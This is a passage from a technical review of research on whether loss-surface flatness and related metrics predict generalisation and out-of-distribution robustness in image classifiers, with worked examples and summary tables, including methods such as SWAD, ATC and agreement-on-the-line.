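where ∇f(xᵢ) lists how strongly the output for example i responds to each weight. For a two-layer network,

‖∇f(x)‖² = ‖x′‖²·A² + B² ≥ 2·‖x′‖·A·B

where x′ is the input with a 1 added for the bias. Among the hidden units that respond to x, A is the length of the vector of their output weights and B is the length of the vector of their activations. The output can't exceed A·B in size, so A·B must be at least 1 to produce a label of 1 or −1. With 30 inputs, ‖x′‖ is √31, or about 5.6, and the sharpness can't go below about 22.3. The memorising network reaches this limit. So does a network with four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two inputs, which is right about every possible input.

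Without biases, the cut has to pass through the centre of the cube, so each unit responds to about half of all inputs and can't single out one example. Wen and colleagues prove that all the flattest solutions then do well, given enough training data. They also tested two kinds of normalisation, which rescale the hidden units' outputs either unit by unit (batch normalisation) or example by example (layer normalisation):

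| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise in experiments? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In the network with biases, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but did much worse on new data. In the network with layer normalisation, SAM generalised almost perfectly. An equally flat solution for that network memorises the data, so flatness can't explain why SAM found the one that generalises. Wen and colleagues conclude that SAM relies on some other mechanism, which they don't identify.

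So a low test error after SAM is not enough to show that flatness caused it, although flatness does guarantee a low error in the network without biases. These are very small networks on an artificial task, but the only difference between success and failure was whether the network had biases, which sharpness doesn't measure.

### Making networks sharp on purpose

Another way to test flatness is to prevent it. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) first studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later does well on new data. They trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). The relative flatness measure κ stayed high during memorisation and dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. Neural collapse, the tendency of a network's features to form one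 tight cluster per class, began earlier.

Han and colleagues then changed the training loss to reward a high κ, which means a sharp solution. On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy stayed at around 60%, compared with about 78% at best. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it was about 38% instead of 43%. When they removed the reward partway through training, κ fell from about 2,210 to 1.9 on CIFAR-10 and accuracy recovered, with help from standard regularisation. Suppressing neural collapse in a similar way did not lower accuracy. They conclude that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation, provided that the training features represent the whole distribution and small changes to the features don't change the labels.

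The sharp CIFAR-10 networks still got 60% right, when guessing would get 10%, so "necessary" is a strong word for this result. Han and colleagues also note that encouraging flatness doesn't improve generalisation much. They suggest that ordinary training already favours flat solutions, which would leave little to gain.

There is also a problem with what they changed. κ is expensive to compute, so they used an upper bound on it. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, writes this proxy for one example as

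‖W‖²·‖h‖²·(1 − ‖p‖²)

where W is the matrix of last-layer weights, h is the vector of features that enter the layer and p is the vector of predicted probabilities. The last factor is zero for a completely confident prediction and 0.9 for one spread evenly over ten classes. Rewarding a high value therefore rewards uncertain predictions, which conflicts with the ordinary loss, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. Their networks may have lost accuracy because of this conflict and not because they were sharp.

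The proxy can also change when the predictions don't. With two classes and a single feature of value 1, last-layer weights of 1 and −1 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 10 to both weights makes them 11 and 9, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the weights. ‖W‖² rises from 2 to 202 and the proxy from 0.42 to about 42, while the exact κ stays at 0.42.

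Opazo shows that training on the proxy can push two networks with identical predictions in different directions. Subtracting the average row of W before computing the proxy fixes this. In 45 paired tests of a single training step, networks with the same predictions diverged under the original proxy but not under the corrected one. In longer CIFAR-10 runs, generalisation again fell substantially and recovered when the intervention stopped, but the evidence for a grokking-like delay after memorisation was less consistent.

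The same proxy also does not guarantee robustness. Suppose three training examples have the same input, x = 1, and two have label 1 while the third has label 0. The best possible model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. At that point the average loss is flat only because the nonzero slopes of the individual losses cancel. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss on an example with label 1 by about 0.0023, over 210 times the increase that a published guarantee based on the proxy allows.

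### Regularised networks that are sharper and better

Regularisation can improve a network while making it sharper, which suggests that flatness is not the main reason regularisation works. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained ResNets, VGGs and vision transformers with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, using matched random seeds. The regularised networks, even those trained with SAM, were often sharper by relative flatness and two other measures. They also tended to have higher test accuracy, confidence that better matched their accuracy, greater robustness to perturbations and more consistent predictions between training runs.

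Among unregularised networks, flatter ones had smaller generalisation gaps, but there was no such trend among networks trained with both augmentation and SAM. Pooling the two groups can therefore hide or reverse a pattern that holds within one of them. The sweep by Jiang and colleagues would have missed this difference because it left out augmentation.

Mason-Williams and colleagues think sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In a synthetic task, they moved the boundary between two classes closer to the data. The networks became sharper but still labelled all new examples correctly.

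Differences in the networks' confidence may also explain the results on images. Relative flatness and similar measures get smaller as a network becomes more certain of its training labels, and augmentation tends to keep a network less certain. An unregularised network might therefore look flat mainly because it is overconfident. Jiang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by stopping every network at the same training loss.

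### Sharp solutions that come from more data

More training data is the most reliable way to improve generalisation, and it tends to make solutions sharper. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then measured the volume of the low-loss region around each network's weights, using the training loss on one small fraction for all the networks. They estimated this volume by moving away from the weights in 500 random directions until the loss exceeded 0.1.

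A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits a subset of 600 of them. When loss is measured on only those 600 images, the low-loss region around this network is far smaller than the one around a network trained on the 600 alone, but the first network is much more accurate on test images. The flattest solution is therefore not the best one. Training on the 600 images never finds the better solution, probably because its region takes up so little of the space of weights.

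Many other sharp solutions generalise badly, including networks trained with additional wrongly labelled images, which also occupy small regions. According to Fan and colleagues, gradient descent on a small dataset favours flat solutions that are decent but not excellent. More data shrinks nearly all the regions, but it shrinks those of the poorer solutions faster, so a good solution that was relatively sharp becomes relatively flat.

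They did find the usual correlation between larger regions and higher test accuracy when they varied the batch size instead of the amount of data, so the direction of the relationship depends on what the researcher changes.

Fan and colleagues found that, on modular arithmetic, a network moves steadily from a large, flat region to a small, sharp one as it groks, which also conflicts with Han and colleagues' grokking result. The two studies use different measures. κ describes the last layer relative to the size of its weights, while volume describes the whole network, so grokking is evidence for flatness by one measure and against it by the other.

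### SWAD and unseen domains

The studies so far mostly concern ID data. For shifted data, the best-known case for flatness is *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021). It studies domain generalisation, where a network trains on several kinds of images, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and then classifies another kind, such as sketches.

SWAD averages a network's weights from every training step between the point where the validation loss stops improving and the point where it has clearly begun to rise. The validation images come from the training domains. The average usually lies nearer the middle of a low-loss region than any single set of weights does, and SWAD found the flattest solution in every comparison on PACS.

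Cha and colleagues support the method with an upper bound on the error in the new domain. The bound is the sum of the highest training loss within a radius γ of the model's weights, a term for the distance between the domains and a term for the limited sample size. As in the bound from Zou and colleagues, flatness can lower only part of this sum. The sample-size term also grows without limit as γ approaches zero, which they acknowledge as a weakness of the proof.

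The table gives accuracy on PACS and average accuracy over five benchmarks. CutMix is an augmentation that pastes part of one image into another.

| Training method | PACS, training domains (%) | PACS, unseen domain (%) | Five benchmarks, unseen domain (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 96.6 | 85.3 | 64.2 |
| SAM | 97.4 | 85.5 | 64.5 |
| SWAD | 97.7 | 87.1 | 66.9 |
| SAM and SWAD | | | 65.5 |
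| CutMix | 97.6 | 83.8 | |

SWAD's advertised average gain of 3.6 points is relative to a published baseline of 63.3%. The gain is 2.7 points over the researchers' own rerun of ordinary training, which ran three times longer on the largest benchmark. SWAD also helped on ImageNet shifts, raising accuracy on artworks and other renditions from 36.7% to 38.8%.

It is much less clear that flatness produced these gains. SAM also found flatter solutions than ordinary training on PACS, but its improvement on the unseen domain was not statistically significant. Adding SAM to SWAD made the average 1.4 points worse. Cha and colleagues suspect that SAM makes the weights along the training path too similar, so averaging them helps less. If so, part of SWAD's benefit comes from combining varied solutions, as an ensemble does, and flatness may be a side effect. Separating the two explanations would require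 averaging equally varied weights with and without a gain in flatness.

In-distribution accuracy alone can't explain out-of-distribution robustness either. CutMix raised accuracy on the training domains almost as much as SWAD did, but lowered it on the unseen domain.

### Whether a gain on one shift carries over to others

If one property determined robustness, a method that improved it should help on every shift. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested larger models, self-attention layers (which relate distant parts of an image), data augmentation and pretraining on more data. In their summary, a plus means that the method helped, and a minus means that there was no evidence for it or evidence against it:

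| Method | ImageNet-C | Real blurry photos | Artworks and other renditions | Clothing photos with changed viewpoint, size or occlusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger models | + | + | + | − |
| Self-attention | + | + | − | − |
| Data augmentation | + | + | + | − |
| Pretraining | + | + | − | − |

Two augmentation methods together cut a ResNet-50's error on the renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%, while pretraining on about ten times more labelled images only cut it to 62.8%. Every method that helped on synthetic blur also helped on real blurry photos, so some gains carry over from synthetic to natural shifts.

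Augmentation barely helped networks recognise shop fronts in a new country. Networks trained on North American street images had an error of 27.2% in North America and 56.7% in France. The best augmentation method lowered the French error to 55.4%, and others raised it. Testing on images from an older camera or an earlier year hardly changed any network's error. French shops differ in architecture and design, and distorting the textures of North American ones doesn't prepare a network for that.

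In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test data, using more than 100,000 models. They reached the more optimistic conclusion that methods that help on one shift tend to help on others, even if they were developed for one specific shift.

Most of their shifts come from resampling five datasets with known attributes, such as an object's shape, colour and size. They made an attribute predict the label in the training data but not in the test data, made some of its values rare, or left some out, and they also combined these changes. Across the methods, the hardest single shift was the misleading correlation between attribute and label, and adding another shift to it barely lowered accuracy further.

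The two conclusions may differ partly because the researchers define success differently. On the clothing photos, every method in the Hendrycks study raised the average OOD score, from 55.1 to between 55.3 and 58.3. Hendrycks and colleagues still give these methods a minus because the ID score generally rose by a similar amount. Jeon and colleagues measure the change in accuracy itself, so a method that makes a network better at everything counts as a gain on every shift. Augmentation did improve their networks even without a shift.

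The shifts in the controlled datasets are also more alike than those Hendrycks and colleagues compare, which include changes in art style, country and camera angle. Within each controlled dataset, only the training data change, and the test data always contain every combination of attributes equally often.

Gains were less consistent when Jeon and colleagues moved from the controlled datasets to three collections of real data (wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides). The table compares a plain ResNet-18 with the average of four augmentation methods:

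| Starting weights | Controlled, plain (%) | Controlled, augmented (%) | Real, plain (%) | Real, augmented (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 62.4 | 69.8 | 53.9 | 51.2 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 81.5 | 83.7 | 61.6 | 68.3 |

Without pretraining, augmentation improved results by more than 7 points on the controlled data but slightly lowered them on the real data, by an amount close to the margin of error. Vision-language models used without further training, from CLIP to GPT-4o, averaged 82% on the controlled data and 32% on the real data.

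The most plausible reading is that general improvements carry over widely between similar shifts, while effective robustness depends more on the shift.

### Slightly stronger versions of the same shift

Robustness may not even carry over to a stronger version of the same shift. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added ten levels of noise to handwritten digits. They trained networks on clean digits and digits with the lightest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 domain generalisation methods. For each method, they picked the three of 20 networks that did best at level 4. The table shows those networks' accuracy at levels 4 to 6. CAD is one of the domain generalisation methods, and Mixup trains on blends of images.

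| Network and method | Level 4 (%) | Level 5 (%) | Level 6 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional network, ordinary | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Small convolutional network, CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Small convolutional network, Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |

Some of the drop is expected, since more noise makes the digits harder for any network to read, but the changes in ranking matter more. CAD is slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4 but more than 10 points behind at level 6. Mixup does much better than ordinary training in the small network but much worse in the ResNet-50. A metric that ranked these networks correctly at level 4 would therefore rank some of them wrongly at level 6. Researchers usually report ImageNet-C results as an average over all the levels, which could hide this reversal.

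Li and colleagues suggest that a network trained in the ordinary way relies on small local details, which predict the digit very well until the noise destroys them. Maps of the most important pixels suggested that a network trained with CAD relied more on the digit's overall shape.

Training on strong shifts made networks robust to every milder version on some tasks, but on others it helped little or even lowered accuracy on milder shifts. CLIP models adapted to new tasks very well, but if a kind of shift was rare in their pretraining data, even a mild version could make them lose more accuracy than networks trained from scratch. Further training on that shift made them considerably more robust.

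## Combining several metrics with a description of the shift

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues call for a "multi-faceted analysis" that considers several properties of each network, though they score their own eight metrics one at a time. If the best network changes with the shift, extra metrics alone can't predict which one it will be. Any fixed formula for combining them gives one number per network, so it ranks the networks in the same order on every shift, just as a single metric does. To predict a change in the order, the formula has to take the shift into account.

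### Two numbers for each model

In the earlier regression example, models A and B were wrong about different features, so the better model depended on the variances of those features. The squared coefficient errors were (0.01, 0.25) for A and (0.16, 0.01) for B. The first number alone always favours A, and the second always favours B. The plain sum, 0.26 against 0.17, always favours B too. To get the right order on every shift of this kind, we have to multiply each number by the variance of its feature in the shifted data before adding:

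| Variances (v₁, v₂) | Weighted sum for A | Weighted sum for B | Better model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | 0.27 | 0.33 | A |
| (3, 2) | 0.53 | 0.50 | B |
| (1, 3) | 0.76 | 0.19 | B |

The description of the shift, here the two variances, matters as much as the second metric. Unlabelled inputs from the new distribution are enough to estimate this description.

Two metrics are no longer enough if the features become correlated. With a covariance of c between them, the excess error is

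v₁·e₁² + v₂·e₂² + 2c·e₁·e₂

Let both variances be 1 and c be 0.9. If A's two errors have opposite signs and B's have the same sign, the excess errors are 0.17 for A and 0.24 for B. If A's errors have the same sign and B's have opposite signs, the excess errors are 0.35 for A and 0.10 for B. The squared errors are the same in both cases, so we need the product e₁·e₂ as a third metric. The kinds of shift we expect therefore determine which metrics to collect.

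For images, one could predict how much a corruption will hurt a network by measuring the network's sensitivity to noise in each frequency band, multiplying that by the power the corruption adds in the band, and summing over the bands. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe each shift by its frequencies, but they don't measure each network's sensitivity band by band or use the description of the shift in their regressions. This predictor would probably still be incomplete, since training on noise with fog's spectrum did not make a network robust to fog.

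### Testing a combination

A fair test of a combined predictor could go as follows:

1. Choose the outcome first. Shifted accuracy, the gap from training to shifted accuracy, and effective robustness can each favour a different network.
2. Report every shift and architecture separately, including whether the relationship rises or falls.
3. Predict the same outcome from ID accuracy alone, and count only the improvement over that baseline.
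4. Fit the weights on some shifts and test them on others. All severities of one corruption belong on the same side of the split, or the test will mostly measure how well the formula handles fog after fitting to fog.

Nakai and colleagues tried a simple version of the last step. They picked measures by their results on one labelled set of shifted images, then used those measures to choose networks for another set. This beat choosing networks at random when the aim was a small gap between training and shifted accuracy, but it did not beat choosing them with the original test images. Both shifted sets contained Gaussian noise, so the test was easier than a move from noise to fog would be.

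The fourth step matters because a regression can fit well by chance. If k metrics have nothing to do with accuracy, a regression on n independent models still has an average R-squared of k/(n − 1):

| Number of models | 1 metric | 3 metrics | 8 metrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 33 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

With only ten networks, eight metrics unrelated to robustness would still appear to explain almost all the variation in it. The 33 CLIP models aren't independent, so they provide less information than 33 independent models would.

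Picking the best metric instead of combining several has a similar problem. With ten models, an unrelated metric has about a 5% chance of an R-squared above 0.40. With eight independent, unrelated metrics, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.40 is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

Overlapping metrics cause a different problem, because their regression weights are unstable. Suppose ID accuracy correlates at 0.80 with shifted accuracy, a second metric correlates at 0.78, and the two metrics correlate at 0.95 with each other. Together they have an R-squared of 0.644, barely above the 0.640 of ID accuracy alone. In standardised units, the regression gives ID accuracy a weight of 0.61 and the second metric 0.21. If the second metric's correlation with shifted accuracy were 0.82, which is well within sampling error for a few dozen models, the weights would be 0.22 and 0.62. Neither pair of weights is therefore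 evidence of which property matters. The choice of weights also becomes important if the two metrics are no longer closely correlated under a new shift or for a new kind of network.

An average can also hide failures on individual shifts. A metric with a tau of 0.8 on two shifts and −0.6 on a third averages 0.33, the same as a metric that scores 0.33 on all three, but only the first would badly mislead someone using it on one of those shifts.

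### The 2020 competition on predicting generalisation

The largest public test of such predictors concerned ID data. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) invited participants to write code that takes a trained image classifier and its training data and returns a number that should be higher for networks with larger generalisation gaps. The competition used 550 networks in eight tasks, each with its own combination of dataset, architecture and training settings. Participants could examine two tasks in full and see their scores on two more, while the remaining four were hidden and decided the winner. The competition scored entries using a form of conditional mutual information, like the one in the earlier sweep of 2,187 networks.

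None of the tasks included shifted test images, but the hidden tasks tested whether a measure developed on some datasets and architectures still worked on others. A combined predictor of OOD robustness would also have to work on datasets and architectures it wasn't developed on.

The winning measure was a combination of two. Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, multiplied these quantities:

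- the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares how widely a network's features are scattered within each class with how far apart the classes are, so that tight, well-separated clusters score low;
- the error on images made by averaging two training images of the same class.

They multiplied the two measures because the scale of many measures varies between networks, which makes adding them difficult. Both are relative quantities, so multiplying them avoids this problem.

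The table compares the product with the team's two other final measures, which use margins (distances from examples to the boundary where the network's predicted label changes). It also includes a later measure from *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023). Higher scores are better.

| Measure | Average on the first four tasks | Average on the four hidden tasks |
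| --- | --- | --- |
| Product of clustering index and error on averaged images | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| Margins on averaged images | 31.6 | 13.9 |
| Margins on images with altered colours, zoom and so on | 30.1 | 9.3 |
| Constrained margins (2023) | 29.3 | 27.0 |

Of the team's three measures, the product did worst on all of the first four tasks but best on three of the four hidden ones. Anyone who chose by early scores would have submitted a measure that did much worse than the product in the final.

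It is also unclear how much combining the two measures helped. On SVHN, the product scored 32.1, compared with 8.0 for the clustering index and 22.8 for the error on averaged images. On CIFAR-10, the product scored zero, while the clustering index alone scored 1.8. Natekar and Sharma give no separate scores for the two measures on the hidden tasks because they could submit only a few measures to them.

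Mežnar and Škrlj (2020), in *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning*, searched more widely and came eighth. They began with seven simple metrics, such as the share of weights that had changed a lot during training, and added, reversed or left out each one. Of the 3⁷ = 2,187 possible combinations, they kept the one that scored highest on the networks provided. The best combinations resembled each other, which Mežnar and Škrlj took as a sign that the result was meaningful. But combinations that share most of their metrics will have similar scores even if they fit by chance.

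Mouton and colleagues beat the winning product with a single measure, the constrained margin. An ordinary input margin is the distance from a training image to the nearest point where the label changes, in any direction. Most directions are irrelevant to real photographs, so Mouton and colleagues search only the three to eight in which the training images vary most. This raises the average tau from 0.24 to 0.66.

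The improvement came from adding information about the data, much as the variances did in the two-feature example. The measure is still unreliable on some tasks. Its tau is only 0.23 on one, and on another, networks with two and six convolutional layers follow separate trends. The ordinary margin averages 0.24, but ranges from 0.68 on SVHN to −0.14 on a set of flower photographs.

### Average thresholded confidence

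Someone who already has unlabelled images from the new distribution can estimate accuracy more directly. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses the confidence of a network's predictions:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on labelled images from the original distribution. Suppose it is 90%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 90% of those images exceed.
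3. Run the network on the unlabelled shifted images. If 72% of them exceed the same threshold, the predicted accuracy is 72%.

Confidence can be the probability of the most likely class, or negative entropy, a score based on all the class probabilities. The table gives the average error of the negative entropy version in percentage points, along with the errors of two simpler estimates. One takes the network's average confidence as its accuracy, and the other uses how often two separately trained networks agree. All the results are from 2022 and for one architecture, DenseNet-121.

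| Shift | Average confidence | Agreement of two networks | ATC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Entity-13, new subgroups | 21.6 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the classes are the same but the test images show kinds of object absent from training, as if a network trained on some breeds of dog had to recognise others. ATC is still the best of the three, but its average error of 18 points is too large for most purposes.

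A toy problem from the same paper helps explain both the success and the failures. In this version, which uses invented numbers, a classifier adds two features and labels an example positive if the sum is above zero. For positive examples, the first feature is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1. The second feature is spurious, and is usually 0.5 but −0.5 for some misleading examples. Negative examples follow the same pattern with the signs reversed. The classifier is more confident the further the sum is from zero.

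The classifier is wrong about a misleading positive example if the first feature is below 0.5, which is true of 44% of them. ATC sets its threshold at a distance of 0.2 from zero. The examples below it are the misleading ones whose first feature is between 0.3 and 0.7, and these are also 44% of the misleading examples. Errors and low-confidence examples therefore stay equally common however many misleading examples the new data contain. If half of the new examples are misleading, both shares are 22% and ATC's estimate is exact.

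If the first feature now ranges only from 0.1 to 0.6, the classifier is wrong on about 80% of misleading examples but has low confidence on only 60% of them. If half the examples are misleading, ATC predicts an accuracy of 70%, but the true accuracy is 60%. The threshold works for only some shifts, and we can't tell from the labelled original data whether ours is one of them.

Using labelled data from other shifts doesn't necessarily solve this. On another dataset with new subgroups, the paper fitted a regression to a predictor based on the drop in average confidence, using shifts that contained only familiar subgroups. On the new subgroups, the regression cut the predictor's error from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC's error was 10.2 without such a regression.

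### Agreement-on-the-line

ATC looks at each network separately. *Agreement-on-the-Line* uses a whole collection of networks and how often each pair gives the same label, whether right or wrong. On many shifts, agreement on shifted images follows a straight line against agreement on original images, after the probit transformation. For neural networks, this line nearly coincides with the line for accuracy, so one can estimate the accuracy line without shifted labels:

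1. For every pair of networks, compute the agreement on original images and on unlabelled shifted images.
2. Fit a line through these points on the probit scale.
3. Put each network's ID accuracy into the equation of the line to predict its shifted accuracy.

On CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. An ID accuracy of 93% is 1.476 on the probit scale, so the predicted OOD accuracy is 0.857 × 1.476 − 0.205 = 1.060, or 85.5%. The true accuracy line gives 84.8%.

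A more elaborate version also uses how often each particular network agrees with the others on the shifted images, and solves for all the accuracies together. It needs at least three networks. The table compares its average error, in percentage points, with ATC's:

| Shift | R-squared of agreement line | Slope, agreement | Slope, accuracy | Error, agreement method | Error, ATC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
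| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 0.857 | 0.842 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 0.839 | 0.768 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 0.972 | 0.946 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Foggy CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.870 | 0.834 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 0.381 | 0.373 | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| Wildlife photos | 0.424 | 0.411 | 0.700 | 4.95 | 12.12 |

The method's main advantage over ATC is that it can show, without labels, when its estimates may be unreliable. On tissue slides and wildlife photos, where ID accuracy poorly predicts OOD accuracy, the agreement line also fits badly. This check can still miss errors. On CIFAR-10.2 the agreement line fits almost perfectly but is steeper than the accuracy line, and the method's estimates are off by nearly 4 points on average.

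The theory in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) allows for another mismatch, in which the two lines have the same slope but different intercepts. Spurious correlations are more worrying, because networks that share a shortcut can agree with each other and all be wrong. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that agreement lies above accuracy when there are spurious correlations, so the method would systematically overestimate performance.

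The method also doesn't work for random forests and other older classifiers, whose agreement and accuracy lines differ. Someone with only one neural network can still use the method by saving copies of the network during training and comparing them. The average error with this approach was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

### When to use metrics and when to use unlabelled data

Where unlabelled target images are available, a combination of metrics is worth using only if it outperforms ATC and agreement-on-the-line. Those two methods measure how networks respond to the actual shift, whereas flatness and the path norm depend only on the network and its training data. Nakai and colleagues did not compare their measures with ATC, so their results don't show which is better for choosing a network.

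Low estimation error doesn't guarantee a good choice of model either. *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift* (2025) notes that these methods typically assess one model, while choosing a model requires ranking several. Suppose two networks differ by 2 points and each estimate is off by 3. The ranking is still correct if both estimates are too high, but it reverses if the estimate for the better network is too low and the other is too high.

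Some users would rather have a cautious lower limit on accuracy than a best guess. *ODD* (2025) estimates such a limit from how much classifiers can disagree on the target data. Its average error is smaller than that of its predecessor, Dis², but the true accuracy falls below its limit somewhat more often.

Metrics are more useful when no target images exist yet, such as when a hospital must choose a network before installing a new scanner. Engineers who can forecast how the scanner will change the images can weight the metrics accordingly. Metrics can also suggest what to fix. ATC might predict 72% accuracy without indicating why it is so low, whereas the two numbers for model A show that its second coefficient needs correcting if the second feature is about to vary more.
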